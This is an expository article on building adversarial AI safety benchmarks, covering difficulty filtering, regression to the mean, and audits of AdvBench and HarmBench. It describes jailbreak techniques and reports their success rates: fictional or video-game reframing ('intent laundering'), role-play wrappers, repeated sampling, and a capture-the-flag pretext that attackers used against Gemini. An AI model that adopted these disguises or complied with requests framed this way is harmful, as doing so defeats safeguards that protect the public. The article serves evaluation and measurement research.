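# Adversarial safety benchmarks: how test items are made, and how difficulty filters change what the scores mean

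## How an adversarial safety benchmark is built and what a difficulty filter does

An adversarial safety benchmark is a set of hostile test items used to measure how often an AI system does something harmful. Some items are plain requests for dangerous help. Others disguise the same requests to get past the system's safeguards, or hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read. A safeguard is anything used to stop harmful output, such as training the model to refuse or adding a separate classifier that screens inputs and outputs. Developers and outside researchers use benchmark scores to compare models and judge their safeguards.

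Builders usually produce far more items than they publish. They discard broken and repeated items and then, very often, the items that existing models handle well, because a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. This last step is a difficulty filter, and it changes what the score means. A 40% failure rate on items chosen because another model had failed them does not mean the same thing as a 40% failure rate on items that nobody had pre-tested.

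### From one request to a failure rate

A test item starts as a seed, which is a plain harmful request, such as one for a message that tricks bank customers into giving up their passwords. Most models will refuse the seed, so the builder rewrites or wraps it to make an attack prompt, perhaps as a scene in a play about fraudsters. The model under test responds to the attack prompt. A judge, either a person or another model, then compares the response with the original seed and scores it 1 if it contains the harmful help and 0 if it doesn't. The attack success rate is the share of items that score 1.

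Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write these steps as functions. Let P be the seed, τ the transformation that disguises it, L the system under test and J the judge. Then, over n items,

attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ J( L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ )

The seed appears twice because the judge has to check the response against it. For example, a model that writes a harmless play about fraudsters has followed the attack prompt but hasn't failed the test. For a direct request, τ leaves the seed unchanged.

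The formula doesn't specify the number of tries. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. If an attack prompt works with probability p on one try, it works at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1% and K = 392, that is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave one jailbreak method 392 tries per seed and its rival one, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. They also ran another study's seeds, with no disguise, fifty times each through Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study, at a very high randomness setting. For 83% of the seeds, at least one response counted as a success. Much of the apparent success of jailbreak methods may therefore come simply from repeated tries.

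### Who attacks, and where the items come from

Before writing any items, a builder needs a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and change. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight et al., 2025) lists questions a threat model should answer. Is the attacker the user or an outside party? Can they query the model repeatedly? Do they have the model's weights, or can they see only its replies?

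In the simplest threat model, an unskilled user makes a harmful request directly. In a jailbreak, the user disguises the request. Benchmark builders mostly assume a "black-box" jailbreaker, who can only send text and read the answer, and they mostly test one message at a time. Wang and colleagues think single-message jailbreaks get too much attention, because models hardened against them remain highly vulnerable to attacks that unfold over a conversation. They also doubt that anyone with the model's weights would bother with elaborate prompts, since a little extra training is generally enough to break the safeguards.

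Agents face another kind of attacker: a third party who plants instructions in an email, document or web page that the agent reads while working for an innocent user. The harm is now an action, so the definition of a successful attack has to change. An agent may start to follow the planted instructions but never finish. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes WASP, a benchmark for web agents that counts starting and finishing separately.

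Finally, an attacker can split a harmful project into many requests that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) addresses this problem. A judge who reads any single response will find nothing wrong with it, so the test item has to be the whole series of requests.

Maple and colleagues also distinguish the hazard (the kind of harm) from the attack (the mechanism that draws it out). Any attack can be paired with any hazard. Coverage, the share of the intended cases that the final test still includes, therefore has at least two dimensions, and a benchmark can include every hazard on its list but few kinds of attack.

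*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024. People, mostly the researchers who published the datasets, wrote about half of them by hand. Another 26 came from templates with slots to fill. Language models wrote every item in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023, and many other builders used a model to expand or rewrite a small human-written set. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their items from older ones. A few datasets came from public contests in which people compete to break a system. Very few consisted of natural conversations between users and models, which limits what the datasets can show about what real users send.

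The choice of method depends partly on the threat model. Experts, or models imitating experts, can write direct requests fairly quickly. For jailbreaks, builders rely on rewriting by a language model, contests, and automated search, in which a program tries many variants against a model and keeps those that succeed. This search already selects for difficulty before the builder applies any filter. Planted instructions need a working environment with fake websites, inboxes and tools, and Wang and colleagues warn that the engineering effort will tempt researchers to oversimplify their threat models. Logs of real use could in principle supply items for all four threat models, if builders can find the attacks in them.

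### Four filters

The candidate pool is everything the builder has generated. The next steps vary in detail between teams, but a typical order is to check validity, remove duplicates, filter by difficulty, and then balance the remaining items.

A validity check establishes whether a model that complied with an item would really be doing harm. Chouldechova and colleagues went through the 160 "harmful" seeds behind one large jailbreak comparison and found requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten seeds about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's usage policy if a model complied, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. Safeguards often "failed" in that category, which is unsurprising when most of its seeds were not clear violations. Some builders now use models to do the check. For *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), researchers kept a sampled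 question and answer only if three judge models all confirmed its safety label. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of language understanding, used human checkers, with five annotators looking at each machine-made item that reached them. For its sentiment task, the whole curation process discarded 86% of the attack programs' output on average.

Removing duplicates is more mechanical. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, pooled the seeds of two well-known benchmarks, converted the text to lower case, and dropped any seed whose wording was at least 90% similar to that of one already in the set, which left 876 seeds. A rule like this catches copied sentences but misses requests for the same thing in different words.

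The builder then applies a difficulty filter, running the surviving items past one or more filter models and keeping or dropping each item based on the results. The filter models may be full chatbots or separate safeguards. For an attack prompt, "difficult" means difficult for the safeguard, so the simplest rule keeps the attacks that worked. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) tests professional skill and has no hostile items, but it documents its rule unusually clearly. Leading models scored so high on a pool of 599 tasks that there was little room to separate them. The builders grouped the tasks by simulated setting, or "world", and kept the ten worlds with the lowest average scores from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Any model that played no part in building the benchmark is a held-out model, and the difference between filter models and held-out models matters a great deal.

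The last step is balancing, in which the builder sets quotas so that no category dominates. For ControlBench, a test of whether people can stop or redirect an agent, Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, had a language model score a large pool of generated tasks, had people remove duplicates and artificial cases, and ended with 150 tasks in each of six risk categories. Quotas correct imbalance only in the property they are set on, so balancing by type of harm does not change the mix of attack methods that remains after the difficulty filter.

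### Why builders want hard items

Benchmark builders usually add a difficulty filter because of saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores can no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable. They call it stagnation when the top models are indistinguishable but still far from that ceiling, in which case a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

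Akhtar and colleagues' index of saturation is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. Suppose five safeguards take a test of 400 attacks, and the best blocks 99% while the fifth blocks 97%. The researchers replace the test size with its square root so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate their analysis, which means 400 items count as 20. The standard error is then about 0.044, R is about 0.45, and the index is about 0.81, which they class as high. If the items were harder and the same five safeguards scored between 60% and 80%, the index would fall to about 0.14. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in their study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or above.

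*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers loosened an input filter's threshold step by step. The share of prompts that got an answer stayed near zero over a wide range of settings on AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, but rose substantially on the unsafe half of another set, XSTest. Someone who tuned the filter on AdvBench alone would have learned almost nothing about the threshold's effect.

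A bigger test also restores some resolution, but it needs many more items when scores are near 100%. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the remaining errors as going from 80% to 81%, but takes far more data to detect. Harder items restore resolution with less data. According to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), most of the field has taken this approach, either by writing harder benchmarks or by continually refreshing old ones.

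Saturation can be good news. If every leading safeguard blocks every direct request in a valid and varied set, then direct requests of that kind are close to a solved problem, which is useful to know when deciding whether to deploy a model. A difficulty filter removes those requests from the benchmark, so the scores no longer show that safeguards block them.

### Three things a score might describe

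Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate, like a survey result. Their version of a threat model includes a probability distribution over harmful goals, and the rate on the test estimates the rate over that distribution. One should therefore always be able to ask what the test items are a sample of.

A benchmark might sample the candidate pool, meaning everything the builder's methods can generate. It might instead sample the attacks that hostile people actually send, or all use, where attacks are scattered among millions of ordinary requests. A benchmark is representative to the extent that its mix of items matches whichever of these the builder has named, and it can match one while matching the others very poorly.

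*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating how often a model fails across all use by multiplying its failure rate on a topic by how often that topic comes up in practice. In the paper's example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of a benchmark's self-harm prompts and 95.1% of its hate and toxicity prompts, so it failed on 2.2% and 4.9%. Weighting these rates by each topic's frequency in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, gives about 1 failure in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. The calculation assumes that the benchmark's prompts on a topic resemble the ones people actually send, which is no longer true once a builder has kept only the prompts that some model failed.

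Real attacks are the hardest of the three to describe, because attackers learn. Casual attackers may only ever ask directly, but persistent ones drop what doesn't work, which is roughly what a difficulty filter does. A filtered test could therefore resemble persistent attackers' behaviour better than the unfiltered pool does. This is a decent argument for filtering, provided the attackers face something like the filter model and the builder says which attackers the test is meant to represent.

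### How a filter can reverse a ranking

In an invented example, a pool holds 1,000 attacks: 600 direct requests, 300 role-plays and 100 encoded requests. The builder tests two safeguards, A and B, on all of them, then keeps only the attacks that A missed. The last column is based on the assumption that B's errors are independent of A's within each attack type.

| Attack type | In the pool | A catches | B catches | A's misses (the new test) | Of those, B catches |
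|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 600 | 95% | 80% | 30 | 24 |
| Role-play | 300 | 70% | 75% | 90 | 67.5 |
| Encoded | 100 | 20% | 60% | 80 | 48 |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 76.5% | 200 | 139.5 |

A catches 80% of the items in the unfiltered pool, and B catches 76.5%. On the filtered test, A catches none and B catches about 70%. The filter also reduces the share of direct requests from 60% to 15%, and raises role-play from 30% to 45% and code from 10% to 40%.

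A's zero carries no information, because the builder kept only the items A missed. Had the builder kept B's 235 misses instead, B would score zero and A about 74%. B's drop from 76.5% to 70% comes entirely from the new mix of types, since its rate on each type is unchanged. Weighting those rates 60/30/10 again gives 76.5%. No reweighting can raise A's score, because A scores zero on every type.

Filtering can also reverse the ranking of safeguards that weren't used to do the filtering. Suppose a safeguard C catches 90% of direct requests, 70% of role-plays and 30% of encoded requests. On the full pool, C catches 78% and B catches 76.5%. On the items A missed, C catches 57% and B catches 70%, again assuming that errors are independent within each type. C falls behind because it does best on direct requests, and the filter removed nearly all of those.

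Bowman and Dahl described this problem for language-understanding tests in 2021. Selecting items that one model fails can remove whole skills that the model has already mastered from the test. It can also let another model rank first by making different errors rather than fewer. B, for example, makes 235 errors on the pool against A's 200. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports contradictory rankings among agent benchmarks, but those benchmarks also differ in their environments and metrics, so filtering is only one possible cause.

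It was generous to assume that B's errors are independent of A's. Models share training data and methods, and some are derived from the same earlier model, so they may well miss the same items. Suppose B's errors overlap with A's as much as the table allows. Then B misses all 30 of the direct requests that A missed, 75 of the 90 role-plays and 40 of the 80 encoded requests. It catches 55 of the 200, or 27.5%. With as little overlap as possible, it catches 180, or 90%. In both cases B catches 76.5% of the full pool, with the same rate for each type. The filtered score of a held-out safeguard therefore depends heavily on how much its errors overlap with the filter model's. When the errors are strongly correlated, even reweighting fails, because filtering has changed B's catch rate within each type.

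B, at 27.5%, still beats A, because any safeguard that catches even one attack beats A's score of zero. But the filter distorts comparisons between held-out safeguards. C, whose errors are independent of A's, would score 57% and now be far ahead of B.

There is evidence that filter models share blind spots with other models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that models built on the same base model as the filter model scored much worse. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), which generates research questions, 78.8% of the questions that survived one filter model also survived a second, weaker one. That figure is only loose evidence of shared blind spots, because a weaker model gets more questions wrong in general, which would produce some of the agreement anyway.

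### Keeping the attacks that got lucky

A's zero also depends on A responding to the same attack the same way every time, which chatbots often don't do. Suppose another pool has 1,000 attacks on a single model, of which 100 are strong and succeed half the time, while the other 900 are weak and succeed 5% of the time. The builder runs each attack once and keeps the successes.

About 50 strong attacks and 45 weak ones survive, giving the builder 95 attacks that have all succeeded against this model. When the builder runs them again on the same model, about 25 of the strong ones and 2 of the weak ones succeed. The success rate drops from 100% to 29% even though the model is no safer, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Nearly half of the collection consists of weak attacks that happened to succeed once, and 50 strong attacks are missing because they happened to fail.

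A more lenient filter makes it worse. If the filter gives each attack ten tries and keeps any that works at least once, it keeps nearly all the strong attacks but also about 361 weak ones, and the success rate on a fresh run is about 15%. Requiring two successes out of two leaves about 27 attacks, a much larger share of them strong, and these succeed 46% of the time on a third run. However, this stricter filter discards three quarters of the strong attacks.

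Larsen ran the 876 seed prompts through four small open models at twenty combinations of randomness setting and random seed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed category at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. For one of the four, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the verdict from repeated runs 92.5% of the time. In every model, prompts that drew more compliance were also less stable, so a filter that keeps successes disproportionately selects the prompts on which a single run is least reliable.

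The judge also adds noise. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that attack success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one.

The standard remedy is to select on one set of runs and report on another. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) uses this method to reanalyze SkillsBench, which compares AI agents' performance with and without added "skills". The cases in which skills seemed to hurt performance showed an average loss of 56 percentage points on the runs used to select them, but 10 points on held-out runs (95% interval 3 to 17). Some of the harm was therefore real, but most of the 56-point loss was due to chance.

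## AdvBench and HarmBench: harmful requests that safeguards recognise too easily

AdvBench (2023) and HarmBench (2024), two older collections of harmful requests, show why builders have good reason to accept the distortions that a difficulty filter causes. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) counted more than 5,700 papers citing these two sets or the main ones derived from them. Most models refuse nearly all of the AdvBench requests when asked directly, and often do almost as well on the plainest part of HarmBench. Researchers disagree about how much those refusals prove.

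### What the two sets were for

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built AdvBench to test an attack they had invented. Their program searches for a string of odd-looking text that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. To test this, they needed requests that models would otherwise refuse. They wrote 50 by hand, then repeatedly showed an "uncensored" chatbot five examples and asked for ten more, until they had about 500.

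The researchers then tested 388 of these requests on commercial models. With no attack, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8%, GPT-4 with 8%, and PaLM-2 and two versions of Claude with none. When the researchers tried several attack strings on each request and counted it as a success if any of them worked, GPT-3.5's rate rose to 86.6%. The low starting rate was useful because it meant the attack must have caused nearly all of the rise. AdvBench's requests were easy to refuse by design, and this became a problem only when people started treating refusals as a measure of safety.

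Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* as a common test for comparing attacks, and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. They wrote the requests by hand, guided by a GPT-4 summary of four AI companies' usage policies. Of the 510 requests, 200 are "standard" one-liners modelled on AdvBench and a similar set. Another 100 ask for copyrighted text, 110 come with an image, and 100 are "contextual", meaning they include supporting material such as a profile of the voter to be misled. Later benchmarks, including Jailbreak Distillation, used HarmBench requests as seeds.

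The HarmBench team also reviewed the candidates several times and removed or altered any that people might plausibly ask for innocent reasons. This is a sensible validity check, but it tends to leave requests that a safeguard can spot from the wording, because a one-line request with no innocent reading usually has to state its purpose. The *GuidedBench* (2025) team also wanted clearly malicious requests, but stopped using words like "illegally" to make the malice clear.

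### Triggering cues and near-copies

Golchin and Wetter, who published an audit of both sets in February 2026, say that a realistic attack has three properties. It has ulterior intent, meaning the attacker hides the harmful aim behind a benign-looking request. It is well-crafted, so that it gets past safety filters. It is also out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the prompts that ordinary users send.

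To check the first two properties, the auditors made word clouds of the 40 most common words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench's standard requests. They found many "triggering cues", their term for expressions so plainly negative or sensitive that they set off a safeguard. Inherent cues, such as "steal" or "commit suicide", have bad connotations anywhere, while contextual cues sound bad only next to a harmful request. For example, a parent could say "without getting caught" about hiding a birthday present. The auditors argue that even a barely competent criminal would leave such phrases out.

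They measured duplication by converting each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then comparing every pair, which also caught reworded copies. A request counted as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other request passed a threshold. They ran the same test on equal-sized samples of GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's requests were unique, against nearly 94% of the maths problems. HarmBench had much less duplication than AdvBench, with 16% of its requests duplicated against 3.5% of its maths sample. At the stricter threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's requests still counted as duplicates.

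When the auditors kept one request from each group of near-copies, using a similarity threshold of 0.9, AdvBench shrank from 520 requests to 207, while HarmBench stayed at 200. This is probably because a chatbot wrote AdvBench's requests after seeing five examples at a time, always from the same pool of 50. A chatbot prompted this way tends to repeat the same few themes.

The maths baseline is a little unfair, since one-line commands that open with the same few verbs are bound to look more alike than maths word problems. The auditors also treat duplication as evidence that the sets fail the third criterion, but that doesn't follow, because five hundred near-identical requests could all be very unlike what ordinary users send. Duplication does show that AdvBench contains far fewer separate tests than it has items.

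### What happened when the wording changed

The auditors then had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request, guided by eight worked examples. The rewrite had to replace the triggering cues with neutral or descriptive language and move the scene into an invented setting, such as a video game, while keeping the original aim and all the relevant details. They call this "intent laundering". GPT-5.1 also judged the responses. An attack using an original request succeeded if the response was unsafe, but for a rewritten request the response also had to be practical enough to use in the real world.

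These are the attack success rates for the ten models, in percent, after a single rewrite of each request:

| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, rewritten | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9 | 82.6 | 11.0 | 78.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4 | 79.7 | 8.5 | 70.5 |
| Grok 4 | 17.9 | 90.8 | 36.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 81.2 | 0.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1 | 91.8 | 14.0 | 80.5 |
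| GPT-4o mini | 1.0 | 89.4 | 5.0 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.3 | 92.3 | 21.5 | 81.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.5 | 87.0 | 4.0 | 70.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.5 | 85.0 | 4.5 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0 | 95.7 | 0.5 | 83.0 |
| Mean | 3.9 | 87.5 | 10.6 | 79.1 |

Rewriting the requests had a similar effect on StrongREJECT, a third set that the auditors had not used in designing the method. They removed 25 requests it shares with AdvBench and replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4. On this set, rewriting raised the mean from 3.5% to 88.1%. The auditors also let GPT-5.1 revise the failed rewrites, using the failures as feedback, and within a few rounds every model reached at least 90% on every set. The single-rewrite figures are the better comparison because these later figures count several tries.

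The ranking of the models changed too. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked safest on the original HarmBench requests, with one failure each in 200, but they had the two highest failure rates of the ten models on the rewritten requests. The rank correlation between the two sets of HarmBench results is about −0.1 across all ten models, so a model's rank on the original requests barely predicted its rank on the rewritten ones.

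The auditors conclude that triggering cues largely drive refusals. Their experiment doesn't isolate the cues, though, because each rewrite also moved the request into fiction, which is a well-known jailbreak. Some of the worked examples also turn a single sentence into a long brief with specific questions. Separating these effects would require one version with neutral words and no fictional setting, and another with the setting added and the cues left in, but the auditors tested neither. The jump from 4% to 88% shows that the original scores are a very poor guide to how these models handle disguised requests, but the experiment can't show how much of the jump comes from vocabulary.

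The judge could also be a weak point, since it is hard to decide whether advice about a game world would work in the real one. Three human experts rated 100 responses, and GPT-5.1 matched their majority verdict on 90% for safety and 94% for practicality. Any two experts agreed only 82% and 77% of the time. One verdict dominated the sample, so a judge that gave that verdict every time would also have scored well. Still, errors of this size couldn't produce a rise of 70 or 80 points.

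### A safeguard whose threshold hardly mattered

The November 2026 study *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* tested Jev, a decision model that filters prompts by giving each one a probability of being harmful. Whoever deploys Jev chooses the score at which it blocks a prompt. Raising this threshold hardly changed how many AdvBench prompts got an answer, because their average score was 0.98. The researchers compared AdvBench with XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo, and 200 unsafe ones written as contrasts to them. The unsafe XSTest prompts had an average score of 0.87, and the safe ones 0.14.

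With the threshold at 0.5, Jev blocked 517 of the 520 AdvBench prompts, 181 of the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts and, wrongly, 24 of the 250 safe ones. At 0.9, it blocked 510, 151 and 1 respectively. A developer who looked only at AdvBench and the safe prompts would choose 0.9, because it removes nearly all the false alarms and misses only seven more AdvBench prompts. But it also misses 30 more of the unsafe XSTest prompts, 15% of the total.

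This fits the auditors' account of triggering cues, but the two sets differ in more than vocabulary, and nobody wrote the same request in both styles. Whether a prompt is easy also depends on the system. Without the filter, the small model behind it, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 349 of the 520 AdvBench prompts. AdvBench can still expose a model with weak safeguards, but it can't help anyone choose between good ones.

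### Small, repetitive and often cut down further

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that commonly used safety prompts are too narrow. Most are short, in English, limited to one message and built on the same few sentence patterns. They think this narrowness helps explain why crude tricks work, such as translating a request or putting it in the past tense. It also makes leakage likely, so that a model trained on AdvBench-style prompts will look robust when tested on similar ones. They also find some of AdvBench's requests ambiguous, despite the dataset's bluntness, such as questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places.

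Most of these sets are also small, with between 100 and 500 prompts. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%, which is too wide to separate most pairs of good models. Researchers often cut the sets down further, and Beyer and colleagues list evaluations that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. They say this is partly to focus on harder examples, and they found that many papers document the selection poorly or not at all. Some published AdvBench and HarmBench scores may therefore be based on prompts that were filtered for difficulty without any record of it.

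They also argue for small sets. The attack that AdvBench was built to test needs 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt at its default settings, so many university groups could not run the experiment on a set ten times larger. A small set is also enough when the effect is large, and the auditors did not need thousands of prompts to detect a rise from 4% to 88%.

### Do real attackers write like this?

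The auditors' central claim is that real attackers don't write like AdvBench, but their evidence is thin. For ulterior intent, they cite a 1984 lecture about hidden backdoors in software, a 2002 book on social engineering, and Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which released 38,961 attacks from an organised exercise. For the other two properties, they cite research on evading spam filters and image classifiers, and on detecting unusual inputs. None of these sources is a record of what criminals type into chatbots. The auditors also give no data for their statement that even minimally capable attackers rarely use overt language.

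Some better evidence comes from a November 2025 threat report, in which Google described attackers who posed as cybersecurity researchers, or as students in a "capture-the-flag" hacking competition, to get help that its Gemini model would otherwise have refused. One attacker first asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system that was already compromised, and got a safety response. The attacker then claimed to be in a competition and received useful help. According to Google, this attacker kept using the same pretext for several weeks.

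This supports the auditors in part, since these attackers did hide their intent. But the attacker whose steps Google describes asked plainly first and made up a story only afterwards. That story, about a competition, was dull and believable, unlike a quest in a fantasy game. By this standard, the rewritten prompts may be no more realistic than the originals. Google's cases are the ones its analysts noticed and thought worth publishing, so we can't tell from them how common plain requests are. An unskilled person who asks bluntly for something dangerous is still a real threat, and AdvBench may represent that person tolerably well.

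### What a filter could do with AdvBench

A difficulty filter is the obvious remedy for a set like AdvBench, and it can be applied without agreeing on which words count as triggering cues. If a cue makes a prompt easy to refuse, the filter will tend to remove that prompt.

A difficulty filter can only select from prompts already in the pool. GPT-4o failed none of the 207 distinct AdvBench requests in the audit, and Gemini 3 Pro failed four. A builder who kept only the requests that GPT-4o failed would have an empty benchmark. Someone has to write harder prompts first, and the filter then selects for whatever kind of hard prompt they wrote.

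If a builder pooled the 207 originals with their 207 rewrites and kept only the ones that Gemini 3 Pro failed, four originals and 171 rewrites would remain. About 98% of the new benchmark would then be requests in invented settings. It would be a hard test, but a developer could do well on it by making a model more likely to refuse requests that involve video games. The benchmark wouldn't include the competition pretext that worked on Gemini, because it was never in the pool. The strings that Zou and colleagues' program found would also pass a difficulty filter easily, even though they look nothing like what a person would write.

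Making a test more realistic requires information about attackers, which model failures can't provide. Beyer and colleagues suggest searching collections of real conversations, such as WildChat, for people who were actually seeking harmful information. Writing more specific requests may also help. One HarmBench author spent ten minutes on each request trying to fulfil it using only Google, and succeeded for 10 of 20 sampled AdvBench requests but none of 20 contextual requests from HarmBench. Attacks also succeeded considerably more often on HarmBench's contextual requests than on its standard ones. People wrote the contextual requests, which the audit left out, by imagining particular misuses in detail, and filtering a pool of one-line requests could not have produced them.

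## AFLite and CIFAR-10: controlled experiments on filtered tests

To see how a difficulty filter changes a test, a researcher has to keep the candidate pool fixed, change the filter, and run many models on the remaining items. Some of the most careful experiments of this kind used reading tests and image recognition. They date from 2018 to 2023, so their models are small and old, but they are still useful because the questions have agreed answers and no judge has to decide whether a response was harmful. The researchers also kept the unfiltered pool, so they could compare scores before and after filtering.

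### From swapped answers to dropped questions

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering to deal with a problem in multiple-choice tests. Each SWAG question gives the start of a video caption and four possible endings, one of them real. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and such models tend to leave traces of their style, so a program might pick the real ending without understanding the scene.

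The researchers therefore generated 1,023 wrong endings for every caption and chose among them in rounds. In each round, they trained a group of simple classifiers on 80% of the questions to tell real endings from generated ones by style. In the other 20%, they replaced the wrong endings that the classifiers easily spotted with ones that fooled them. The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time answered fewer than 60% correctly.

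Google then released BERT, a much stronger language model, which soon scored over 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, removed information from the questions to see how BERT did it. BERT still scored 74.8% when given only the four endings without the caption, and 60.4% when the words in each ending were also shuffled. For most questions, then, BERT needed neither the context nor the word order. The original filter had removed only the giveaways that its own weak classifiers could detect.

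The team rebuilt the test with a better text generator and with BERT-Large as the filter model. People scored 95.6% on the new version and BERT-Large scored 47.3%. BERT-Large still beat every other model they tried, so serving as the filter does not always lower a model's rank. But BERT-Large was otherwise the strongest model in the comparison, so a penalty from filtering could have reduced its lead without eliminating it.

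Both tests kept the question and changed the wrong answers. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) dropped whole questions, which is closer to what builders of safety benchmarks do. A WinoGrande question is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 of them, and 53,000 remained after other workers checked them. A new algorithm called AFLite then cut the set to 12,282. It removed one question about a monkey that played with the balls and ignored the blocks because he found them "exciting". A model can answer this by matching the positive word "exciting" to the thing the monkey liked.

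### How AFLite works

AFLite stands for "lightweight adversarial filtering". Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, gave the full account of it. The steps are:

1. The builder trains the filter model on a small part of the data, typically a tenth, and sets that part aside for good.
2. The filter model converts every remaining item into a list of numbers that represents it.
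3. The builder splits the items at random into a training portion and a remainder, trains a very simple classifier on the first, and has it predict the answers to the second. The builder repeats this many times with new splits.
4. Each item gets a predictability score, which is the share of correct predictions among all those made when the item was in the remainder.
5. The builder removes the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round and only if they exceed a threshold.
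6. The builder returns to step 3 with the items that are left, and stops when too few exceed the threshold or the set has shrunk to a chosen size.

In each round, WinoGrande trained 64 classifiers on 10,000 questions each and removed at most 500 questions. About 47,000 questions entered the first round, so each one was held out of training for roughly 50 of the 64 classifiers. With the threshold set at 0.75, a question became a candidate for removal if at least 38 of those 50 classifiers got it right.

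AFLite can therefore remove an item that takes real understanding to answer properly, because it checks only whether a crude classifier can guess the answer from patterns the item shares with others. The same process could filter a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts, and it would presumably remove the harmful prompts with the most obvious triggering cues early.

Le Bras and colleagues ran AFLite on SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither, so guessing gives about 33%. They used three filter models of increasing strength: ESIM, then BERT, then RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. These are the accuracies in percent:

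| | Full set | Random cut | ESIM filter | BERT filter | RoBERTa filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

Stronger filter models produced harder tests for every model tested. Even the weak ESIM filter lowered RoBERTa's score by nearly 14 points. The random cut left as many training items as the RoBERTa filter but lowered RoBERTa's score by only about 4 points, so the smaller training set explains little of the drop.

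People's scores fell too, by about 10 points under the strongest filter. Le Bras and colleagues concede that AFLite may remove items that are simply easy along with items that contain giveaways.

RoBERTa's lead over BERT also depends on the filter. It is 1.3 points on the full set, 9.6 when BERT is the filter model and 5.6 when RoBERTa is. Being the filter model seems to put a model at a disadvantage, since the lead is larger when BERT is the filter, but two models are too few to be sure. The models were also trained on filtered data, so the table mixes the effect of a harder test with the effect of different training.

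### Writers who work against a model

Test items can also be filtered while people are writing them. For *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a passage and asked them to write a statement that the passage implied, contradicted or left open. A model labelled the statement at once and the worker saw its answer. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times at first and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked the statements that the model had got wrong, and the test sets contain only these checked statements.

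In the first round the opponent was a single BERT model, which scores zero on that round's test. In the second and third, each try was against a model picked at random from a group of RoBERTa models trained from different random starting points. These models scored 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds, well below guessing. Nie and colleagues take this to mean that the workers had found weaknesses common to that kind of model rather than quirks of one copy.

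Their results also reverse a ranking, as in the invented example of safeguards A and B. On the second-round test, a BERT model trained on similar data scored 32.6% and RoBERTa scored 19.3%, although RoBERTa led by more than 4 points on MNLI, an ordinary test of the same skill. BERT's score was no better than guessing, and it beat the stronger model only because nobody had selected the second-round items to fool BERT.

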